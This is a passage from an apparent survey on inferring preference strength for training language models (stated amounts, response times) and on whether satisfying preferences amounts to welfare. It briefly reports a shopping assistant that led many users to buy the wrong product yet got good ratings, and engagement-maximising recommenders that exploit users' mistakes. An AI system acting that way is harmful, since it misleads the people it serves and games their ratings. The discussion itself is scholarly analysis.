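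The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, Model 2 writes the better poem, and the models are otherwise identical. Ann and Ben agree about both prompts but care about them differently:

| | Advantage of Model 1 on the medical question | Advantage of Model 1 on the poem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | −5 | −4 |

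Ann prefers Model 1 and Ben prefers Model 2, but they would label every pair of replies the same way, so their datasets are identical, however large. An algorithm given only the labels must return the same model for both, so at least one of them won't get the model they prefer. No rule for combining their preferences would help, because the theorem is about a single developer whose preferences might be like Ann's or like Ben's.

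What the data lack is a common unit for different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions r and r′ represent the same preferences between models exactly when

r′(x, y) = α r(x, y) + b(x), with α greater than 0,

for every prompt x and reply y. Each prompt can have its own zero, but all prompts must share a unit. (Clara's utilities for income in different years had the same structure.) Comparisons within a prompt never relate one prompt's unit to another's.

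Training trades prompts off against each other. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test prompts while training a model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average penalty fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher penalty than they started with.

The theorem assumes that labels contain no randomness, so each one records which reply is better. If Ann and Ben instead chose as Bradley-Terry describes, with β at 1, Ann would pick the better medical answer 99% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time, and Ben's rates would be reversed. With enough labels, an algorithm could tell them apart. The theorem therefore does not refute Bradley-Terry, which supplies the common unit by adding an assumption about noise.

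But the assumption has to be right. Suppose Ann is five times as erratic about medical answers as about poems, and the opposite is true of Ben. Both now pick the better reply 73% of the time on both prompts, so the proof applies again, even with unlimited noisy data.

The theorem also does not cover every kind of ordinal data. If we asked Ann and Ben whether they would rather have the better medical answer or the better poem, their answers would differ. Suppes and Winet imagined this kind of exchange with a toaster and a waxer, and a rich enough set of such choices can determine a cardinal scale. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people to state amounts of money.

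### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their labellers ranked two replies and then gave the most they would happily spend to get the better one instead of the worse. One pair with a high value, 6.34, had a useful list of data structures against a reply that consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a low value, 0.13, had two accurate explanations of the phrase "nuclear family", one a little more formal and informative. The reward model learns to reproduce these amounts by minimising the average of

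(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²,

where w is the labeller's amount. Whitfill and Slocum made the same change to DPO.

The dataset has over 25,000 items, with prompts and replies from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, supplied the amounts. They said that giving an amount made each item take roughly 6 to 10% longer. No two labelled the same training item, but on a small separate set their answers agreed about 67% of the time.

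On held-out items, the model trained on amounts predicted the labellers' amounts with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than ordinary DPO's. So the amounts contain some signal, and differences inferred through Bradley-Terry do not reproduce them well. But ordinary DPO was not trained on amounts, so this comparison can't show which scale is closer to people's real strength of preference.

Whitfill and Slocum also count the spread of the amounts as evidence against Bradley-Terry, because the amounts bunch more tightly around the centre than they would in a logistic distribution, with fewer extreme values. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The logistic curve in Bradley-Terry describes randomness in repeated judgements of one pair, and the model does not specify how the true differences vary from pair to pair.

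A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model they preferred overall. Labellers compared the replies to each prompt, gave amounts, and compared the models as a whole. The version of DPO trained on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In these, the version with amounts was right 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times, counting both as right when the labeller liked the models equally.

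This is the study's best evidence that the amounts carry information about strength of preference, because the benchmark was a choice between models rather than another amount. However, Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which may have exaggerated the gap.

They then used each method to train a full chatbot based on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the test pairs by whether they differed in substance or in style.

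| | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred reply higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, counting each pair in proportion to its amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The version with amounts does somewhat better on items that the labellers valued highly and clearly worse on style, as one would expect from a method that gives up small improvements to get large ones. Whether the trade was good depends on whether the amounts are right.

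The results also vary with the training settings. The table uses λ = 0.1, where λ is the coefficient that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. At 0.01, the figures in the first row become 50.0% and 65.0%, and at 0.25 both are 34.0%. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. It seems safe to conclude that the amounts helped, but not to say by how much.

They also ran a simulation that used an existing reward model as the true preferences, so the strengths in the training data were exact. The version with amounts then achieved 50% more reward than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO after 14,000. Accurate strengths would therefore be very useful if a developer could get them.

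### What the amounts assume

Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that the labellers never paid anything, and cite experimental research which finds that stated and paid amounts do not differ greatly. Because only the ratios between amounts matter, overstatement is a problem only if people overstate some amounts by a larger percentage than others. For example, someone might exaggerate what they would pay for safer medical advice because a high figure seems responsible, but give an honest figure for a better poem.

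Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. These annotators were not naming sums of money, but the same problem could affect people who are. With only one amount per item, a developer can't check whether a labeller would give a similar figure the next day.

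Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is exactly five times as good as one worth $1. This is reasonable for small sums but fails for large ones. Sam, whose utility is the square root of his income, has £40,000 a year. Losing £5 reduces his utility by almost exactly five times as much as losing £1, but losing £20,000 reduces it by 5.7 times as much as losing £4,000. People might name a large sum for avoiding a dangerous mistake. For some labels, labellers instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. This avoids the assumption about money but requires people to judge ratios of importance directly.

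The last assumption is that each labeller's amounts can be rescaled by dividing them by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by saying that multiplying a utility by a constant changes nothing. That is true for one person, but with several labellers, dividing each person's amounts by a different number changes how much weight each person has. If Ben's amounts vary ten times as widely as Ann's, rescaling makes them vary equally. This corrects for Ben being richer or freer with imaginary money, but it also erases the difference if he really cares more.

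Rescaling can also distort comparisons between prompts, since no two labellers saw the same training items. If Ben got more of the medical questions, his amounts would vary widely because his items mattered more, and dividing the amounts by their standard deviation would shrink them.

### What response times add

People take longer over close decisions. Experiments have found this when people pick a favourite colour, choose between gambles, or choose between money now and money later, and even when they only have to say which of two numbers is larger. A quick choice may therefore indicate a strong preference.

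In *Time Will Tell* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer worked out what an observer can infer from response times. They start from the fact that, without an assumption about noise, an observer can't tell from choice frequencies even which option a person prefers on average. Suppose a man chooses between £1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of £20, and his attitude to risk varies from day to day. He takes the gamble on 40% of days. On those days, the gamble's utility may exceed that of the £1 by up to 2.31, whereas on the other days the utility of the £1 is higher by at most 0.83. Averaged over all days, the gamble's utility is higher by 0.05, although he usually turns it down. An observer who assumed that the noise was symmetric would wrongly conclude that he prefers the £1 on average.

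This example depends on the choice of scale, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give £1 a utility of 1 every day. If we instead give £20 a utility of 1 every day, his choices stay the same but the average utility difference favours the £1. Averaging utility over a person's moods requires a common scale, much as adding up different people's utilities does.

Response times can supply that scale if the time each decision takes depends only on the size of the difference the person feels at that moment, and larger differences lead to quicker choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers A to B on average if, for every length of time t, they choose A within t at least as often as they choose B within t. Because quicker choices come from larger differences, the condition means that, for any given size, differences at least that large favour A at least as often as they favour B.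 The average difference therefore can't favour B. The observer doesn't need to know the exact relation between difference and time. On the scale that gives £1 a utility of 1, the man with the gamble is quickest when he chooses the gamble, but he chooses the £1 more often overall. Neither option meets the condition, so the observer draws no conclusion.

If the noise is symmetric, response times also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the time within which the person makes the quickest quarter of their choices of A. That quarter is 20% of all decisions, the same share as the choices of B. The person chooses B when the difference they feel is below zero. Because the noise is symmetric around the average difference, the difference is more than twice the average in another 20% of decisions, and these are the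 quickest choices of A because larger differences lead to quicker choices. The cut-off is therefore the person's response time when the difference is twice the average, so a shorter cut-off time means a stronger preference. In general, if someone chooses A in a share p of comparisons, the right cut-off is the time within which they make the quickest (1 − p)/p of their choices of A. Average or median times can give the wrong answer.

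This method ranks preferences by strength but doesn't give ratios between them. Psychologists' standard account of quick decisions, the drift-diffusion model, goes further. It describes a person as accumulating evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold, +a for one option or −a for the other. The evidence moves towards the better option at an average rate v, the difference in utility, with random fluctuations along the way. Sawarni and colleagues give the resulting formulas:

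P(better option) = σ(2av), and average time = (a/v) tanh(av),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero. Without the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2a, so a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence, has a higher β. With a at 1, the formulas give:

| Difference in utility | Share choosing the better option | Average time (arbitrary units) |
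|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Between the last two rows, the share hardly changes while the time halves, so times can distinguish strong preferences when win rates can't.

Response times can also separate strength of preference from caution. Suppose Ann and Ben both pick the better option 88% of the time, but Ann takes 0.76 units of time on average and Ben takes 3.05. If the model is right, Ben's preference is half as strong as Ann's and his threshold for deciding is twice as high. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices alone determine only the product of the threshold and the difference in utility, while choices and response times together determine both.

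However, the unit of utility still depends on the chooser's randomness, because the formulas fix the size of the random fluctuations in the evidence at 1. If someone's fluctuations, threshold and difference in utility were all twice as large, their choices and response times would be the same.

The time someone takes to choose between two chatbot replies also includes the time they need to read and understand them. Sawarni and colleagues subtract a delay for this, but note that with language the delay may depend on the text. People can spot a spelling error immediately, but they need careful reading and some medical knowledge to notice a dangerous dose. A developer who used response times could therefore conclude that the spelling error mattered more. Treating quick choices as strong preferences assumes that, once reading time is removed, the same difference in utility leads to the same speed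 whatever the replies are about.

### Tests of response times

Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of about 500,000 images that AI systems had generated from text prompts. It recovered rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. But they simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing model's scores as the true rewards. The experiment therefore shows how much response times would help if the drift-diffusion model described people correctly, but doesn't test whether it does.

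Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 real choices made by 98 people in an earlier experiment. Each choice was between a smaller reward on the same day and a reward of 10 after a delay of between one day and a year. The researchers estimated how much people cared on average about money relative to delay, without using information about who made each choice. They then compared this estimate with the average of separate estimates for each person. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two estimates give money and delay the same relative importance. The similarity reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 without them.

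Both figures are high, so response times improved the result only slightly. The benchmark also came from fitting Bradley-Terry to each person's choices, so it could not expose an error in Bradley-Terry. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, although some people are surely more cautious than others. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

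### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, among similar comparisons, quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it needs no formula linking time to strength. The developer first groups the comparisons, for instance by annotator, to avoid comparing a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. Within each group, the developer ranks the comparisons from quickest to slowest and adds a dummy item at the bottom. Training then maximizes the probability of this ranking, assuming that each place in turn goes to one of the remaining items with probability proportional to e^s. For a comparison, s is the reward model's score for the chosen reply minus its score for the rejected one, and for the dummy item, s is 0.

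Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If the reward model gives the quicker choice a difference of 2 and the slower one a difference of 1, the probability of the correct ranking is

e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.49.

If it gives them the opposite differences, the probability falls to 0.22. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would score the two assignments equally, because it uses only the direction of each choice. When a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can include choices without response times.

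On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry using 61 to 83% as much data. It did notably worse when the researchers shuffled the times, so most of the benefit came from the times themselves.

Real annotators' response times were much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues tested them alongside two other measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four judgements per pair. They evaluated the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, where response times performed poorly. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, and the method then needed about 30% fewer pairs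 to match Bradley-Terry.

Response times did not help in this test on real chatbot replies. This may have been because the form also asked annotators to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and give reasons, all of which took time. A simpler form might produce more informative times.

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model ranks better replies above worse ones, so the gain from agreement shows more accurate ordering but not necessarily more accurate strengths of preference. The annotators' true utilities are unknown, so Kaufmann and colleagues could directly check the sizes of the learned differences only in artificial data. On MultiPref, agreement assigns the same strength to a preference whether all four annotators reject a reply for a spelling error or for a dangerous dose.

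## Whether satisfying preferences amounts to welfare

Even if a developer knew exactly which replies Ann prefers and how strongly, the developer would need a further assumption to conclude that those replies are good for her. Ann may prefer a reply that flatters her, or one that keeps her talking at two in the morning when she needs sleep. Whether getting what she prefers makes her better off depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that.

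### Three accounts of welfare

Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and philosophers still commonly use his classification.

| Account | What makes Ann's life go better | What her choices can show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | The world is more as she prefers it to be | Her welfare, if the observer has inferred her preferences correctly |
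| Hedonism | She has more pleasure and less suffering | What she expects to enjoy |
| Objective list | She has more of certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and health, whether or not she wants them | What she believes is good for her |

A preference is satisfied when what the person wants happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. If Ann wants her letter to reach a friend, its arrival satisfies her preference even if she never hears about it.

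Economists mostly rely on the first account, because it lets them draw conclusions about welfare without deciding what people ought to want. For a hedonist, a choice only reflects a forecast of how something will feel, and that forecast can be wrong. *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility* (2004) argues that people choosing between options give too much weight to income and status, and too little to family, friends and hobbies. It supports this with a study of commuting decisions that used self-reported well-being. A commuter who pays £4 to save half an hour may therefore have made a bigger mistake years earlier, by taking a better-paid job far from home. A preference theorist could reply that the commuter wanted the money for the children's sake and never expected to enjoy earning it.

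In 1974, Robert Nozick argued against hedonism by imagining a machine that would give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, so they seem to care about more than their experiences. But their refusal is evidence about what they want, and a hedonist can reply that what people want is not always good for them.

On the objective-list account, Ann's choices are useful evidence about her welfare because she probably knows better than a stranger which friendships are worth keeping. But the list itself has to come from argument. If two people disagree about whether knowledge is good for someone who doesn't want it, watching that person choose won't show which of them is right.

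### Hard cases for preference satisfaction

Some false beliefs cause the preference account little trouble. Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. He wants what is in the glass only because of that mistake, so a friend who cares about his preferences should stop him. Other false beliefs affect what a person wants for its own sake. Someone may want a quiet life because they wrongly think they would fail at anything harder. To cover such people, many philosophers count only informed preferences, those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. Fumagalli defends theories of this kind. However, nobody has seen the choices the person would make if better informed, so the observer has to guess what they would want.

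Counting only well-informed preferences does not solve the problem of addiction. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is always freely available. If welfare were the total of satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, taking this drug would greatly improve a person's life. Parfit's remedy is to ask which life as a whole the person prefers. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even if the drug were always available.

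Someone's answer to that question may depend on when they give it. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) describes an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues in which long-term heroin addicts put a real-money price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who were not craving the drug at the time paid significantly less than those who were, although the future situation was the same for both. At least one group seems to have misjudged how much they would want the dose. Maria might likewise give different answers before and after a cigarette.

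Sacrifice for others raises another difficulty. A man gives a kidney to his brother and lives with worse health, but all things considered, he preferred to give it. If satisfying that preference is what makes his life go better, he sacrificed nothing. A defender of the preference view can reply that only preferences about the man's own life count, but his brother's survival may be among the things he most wants in his own life. Kőszegi and Rabin add that choices may not show whether giving makes the giver happier. Suppose two people share whenever they have the chance, one because she enjoys it and the other because she would feel guilty if she refused. The second would be happier if nobody gave her the chance.

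People can also adapt their preferences to deprivation, as Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have discussed. A girl whose family never let her attend school may come to want nothing beyond housework. She gets what she wants, so on the preference account her life is going well. One could ask what she would want after trying school, but she might still prefer the life she knows. A preference theorist must then either accept her answer or appeal to something other than her preferences. Yet adaptation isn't always a defect. Someone who can no longer walk and comes to prefer swimming to hiking has adapted sensibly. The difference between the two cases is hard to explain without some view of what each person has lost.

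The last case, from Parfit, concerns remote events. You meet a seriously ill stranger and want her to recover. She does, but you never hear of it. It would be odd to say that her recovery made your life better. Hedonists avoid this conclusion because the recovery doesn't affect your experience. But they must also say that years of deception by a partner don't harm someone who never feels the effects, which many people find just as implausible. Counting only preferences about one's own life gives the more natural answer in both cases, although the kidney donor case shows how unclear that restriction is.

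These cases make it hard to believe that being better off is just getting what one prefers. They count less against Daniel Hausman's weaker claim that preferences are good evidence of welfare when people choose for their own benefit and judge it well. In most of the cases, people either aren't choosing for their own benefit or misjudge it.

### Welfare judgements from conflicting choices

Behavioural welfare economists try to measure welfare even though people's choices often conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard but do not require it to rank every pair of options. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available.

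They describe each choice by a set of options X and an ancillary condition d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but that an outsider judging their welfare should ignore, such as which option is the default. If C(X, d) contains whatever the person is willing to choose, then x is better than y, written x P* y, when

y is not in C(X, d) for any relevant situation (X, d) in which X includes both x and y.

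Suppose an irrelevant number influences what Leo will pay, as people's social security numbers did in the experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. He will pay up to £8 for a bottle of wine after hearing a low number and up to £20 after a high one. At £5 he buys the wine whatever number he has heard, so by the rule buying is better for him. At £25 he always refuses, so refusing is better. At prices between £8 and £20, such as £12, he buys after the high number and refuses after the low one, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. If the two limits were £13 and £14, the rule would leave the options unranked only for prices in that narrow range. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as such inconsistencies shrink.

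The rule can't rank options in a circle, provided the relevant situations include a menu of all the options in that circle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c and c above a. Then a person could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because they never choose b when a is available, c when b is available, or a when c is available. But people do choose something from such menus.

The rule can also leave two options unranked when someone's choice between them changes with the size of the menu. In an example based loosely on a well-known experiment, someone takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps taking nothing was best on the large menu, or perhaps strawberry was best and the number of flavours overwhelmed the person. Bernheim and Rangel regard both judgements as potentially valid.

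As with Sen's dinner guest and the last apple, someone has to decide which features are part of the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if another person made the choice. A red car would still be red, so colour is part of the option. But "chosen by Maria this evening" would be false if a friend chose for her, so they treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition.

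In the morning, Maria would choose not to smoke that night, but at night she smokes, so the rule leaves the two options unranked. Some people would ignore her night choice because of the craving. Others would ignore her morning choice because they think she can appreciate the pleasure of smoking only at the time. Asking her which choice to follow doesn't help, because she would have to answer at some time, and an answer given in the morning would be just another morning choice.

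Bernheim and Rangel would therefore exclude a choice if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to London are sometimes injured because they look only to the left before stepping into the road. They know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the person encounters cues associated with the drug. They would set aside choices made near such cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. If Maria's evening choices are of this kind, they would judge her welfare by her morning choice.

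The rule works well when framing makes choices conflict, but it does little about consistent choices that seem bad for the chooser. If the girl who never went to school turns down every offer of lessons, however it is framed, the rule ranks staying at home above school. It also counts the kidney donor as better off for having donated. Bernheim and Rangel can accept these results because they define welfare in terms of choice. Anyone who thinks of welfare as how well a life goes has to decide whether to accept that definition.

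### Mistakes and the error-free chooser

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices alone cannot reveal welfare even if people never make mistakes, because a person's well-being may depend on options they didn't take. Suppose a woman is tempted by candy, so that

u(apple, nothing else on offer) > u(candy, both on offer) > u(apple, both on offer).

A person might take candy whenever it is available, although she would be happiest if there were only an apple. Offering her a choice between a menu with just the apple and a menu with both might not reveal this. She may pick the larger menu because picking the smaller one would mean admitting that she can't resist temptation. To conclude that she would be better off without the candy, economists need either other evidence, such as happiness surveys, or an additional assumption.

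With suitable assumptions, choices can reveal both a person's mistakes and their preferences. Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with bets on a fair coin:

| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 4 apples | 4 oranges |
| Second bet | 5 oranges | 5 apples |

After three heads in a row, a woman picks the first bet, even though the second gives her the same chance of each fruit and more of whichever she wins. Her earlier bets for money suggest that she commits the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that tails is due after a run of heads. She therefore thinks she is probably choosing between 4 oranges and 5 apples, and her choice implies that she prefers oranges. An observer who didn't recognise her mistake could not have learned this from her bet.

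The inference assumes that money is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails. But she could also be making no mistake and just enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such alternative explanations are always available. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the gambler's fallacy because it predicts her behaviour in new cases, while the special taste for tails has to be added after the fact. This seems a good reason for choosing between explanations of a statistical error, but it is less decisive about whether Maria is wrong to smoke.

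*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes mistakes as actions people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. This suggests a more ambitious project of working out what a person would prefer if they made no errors, and using those preferences to measure welfare. Economists call this preference purification.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the project implicitly treats a person as a rational agent with stable preferences inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Such an inner agent need not exist. A cafeteria customer might take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. She could know everything about both foods, pay full attention and have perfect self-control, and still want whichever she sees first. If she has made no error of reasoning, we can't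 find out which food she really prefers by removing errors.

*The econ within or the econ above* replies by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural reading, purified preferences are those the person would have if their attitudes were coherent, so they don't have to exist inside anyone.

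This answers the complaint about psychology, but it may not identify a unique set of preferences. The customer's preferences would be coherent if she always preferred fruit, or if she always preferred cake. If she also says that she wants to eat better, an economist has some reason to choose fruit, but that reason depends on giving weight to what she says. Purification works best when someone has made an identifiable error, like the pedestrian in London, and worst when a preference varies with the setting without any error to correct.

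### Engagement and considered preference

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, apply revealed preference on a very large scale. Many infer what people want from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent watching. A considered preference, by contrast, is what someone says they want after thinking about it.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform's user to a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill the bowl, not realising that the guest would rather someone took it away. They model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

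Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and there is a probability q after each item that it wants more. Time spent on an item costs W, which is what the user could have gained elsewhere. The average length of a visit, T, and its average net value, S, are

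T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the time when the reflective side is still interested. The second covers the extra items that the user watches on impulse, which bring no value and cost time. If S would be negative, the user doesn't visit at all. With v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.8, making the content harder to stop watching has these effects:

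| Probability of moving on by impulse (p) | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform sees visits grow steadily until the user suddenly leaves. Engagement is highest when the user gets nothing from the visit. But if p were 0 and the platform raised q to 0.9 by offering content of more lasting interest, visits would also average 10 items and be worth 10 to the user. Visit length alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

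Content that is harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.8p in the same example, the value of a visit increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Engagement keeps growing until visits average about 13.6 items and are worth nothing. A platform that reduced engagement whenever it could would therefore make some users worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. They also assume a benevolent platform, but a less benevolent one could exploit what it learned about people's mistakes. In *Steering Fallible Consumers*, Kőszegi, Paul Heidhues and Mats Köster find that it is typically harmful when online intermediaries use good information about people's mistakes to steer them towards products.

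*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with considered preference on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

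The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
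| Reader wants to see such tweets: political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants only slightly preferred its selection overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones. This is good evidence that engagement and considered preference diverged for political tweets, but not that they diverged for tweets in general. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about every tweet, unlike in ordinary scrolling. The study also covers only one version of the algorithm.

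In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The analysis chose from so few tweets that a real feed based on people's answers might look different. Still, the result is a reason not to treat considered preferences as welfare, because people may want, on reflection, to hear mainly from their own side, which may or may not be good for them.

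### What an annotator's label stands for

Annotators in RLHF usually judge replies meant for other people, whereas someone scrolling through a feed is choosing for themselves. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, for example, mostly compared answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. An annotator who prefers one answer about a medicine isn't going to take the medicine, so even with a perfect theory of how preferences relate to the chooser's welfare, we would not know what that label implies for the customer.

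Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that an annotator's judgement can have:

| Role | What the label does | Whom to recruit | If annotators disagree with the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Applies the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to consider | People likely to judge as the designers would | The designers can overrule them |
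| Evidence | Gives the designers a reason to believe something, for example that a dose is dangerous | People with relevant knowledge, or a representative sample if the question is what the public thinks | The designers have a reason to reconsider |
| Authority | Helps decide what the system should do, because of whom the annotators represent | A random or representative sample of the public | The designers have a reason to accept the decision anyway |

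Ouyang and colleagues said they were training the system to follow their own preferences as researchers, and when hiring annotators they favoured applicants who agreed with them. Coyne classes the annotators' role in that project as extension. An early Anthropic project let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement, so Coyne classes their role as evidence. Annotators have the role of authority in jury learning, a method in which a developer chooses which groups' judgements should decide a case, and in what proportions.

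Annotators' preferences bear directly on users' welfare only when annotators serve as a source of evidence, and only if they are good judges of what helps users. When annotators extend the designers' judgement, the reward model learns what the designers think a good reply is. When annotators exercise authority, a decision can be legitimate without being best for the person who asked. Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each question. They would supply evidence about a medicine's dosage, extend the company's judgement about tone, and exercise authority over whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

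Developers often leave annotators' role unclear. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. If annotators interpreted the instruction differently, the reward model learned a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but calls for empirical work on how instructions affect their judgements.

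A developer could instead ask users to rate the replies they receive. Users know more about what they wanted, but in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people gave good ratings to an assistant that had led many of them to buy the wrong product.

### Replacing preferences with richer accounts of value

Some researchers conclude that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a preference order mixes a person's values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or giving in to what others expect. A preference order also omits reasons. It can record that a person ranks honesty above comfort, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. Knowing that reason might help a system apply the value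 in a new situation.

Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the written principles that some developers now give AI systems, because ordinary text doesn't specify what a value is or how values relate to one another. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent values together with their justifications and social setting. For example, a health assistant might learn that a user who asks about living well wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life.

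A defender of preferences can answer that people can also have preferences about motives and reasons. In principle, one option could be "a career chosen freely" and another "a career chosen under pressure". Edelman and colleagues reply that describing options in such detail would make the set of possibilities impractically large. This is a good practical argument for storing reasons separately, but it doesn't show that preferences can't express what matters.

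They also point out that economists who exclude choices made under ancillary conditions must rely on judgements that preferences don't supply. This is a fair criticism of Bernheim and Rangel's approach, but it also applies to thick models. To separate a value from a craving or a fad, somebody has to decide what qualifies as a value. Edelman and colleagues would start from things that most people recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, and let individuals and communities decide which to endorse. This makes the judgement explicit and open to dispute, which is better than hiding it in the choice of data. It is unknown whether the resulting systems would serve people better. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

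### When systems change what people want

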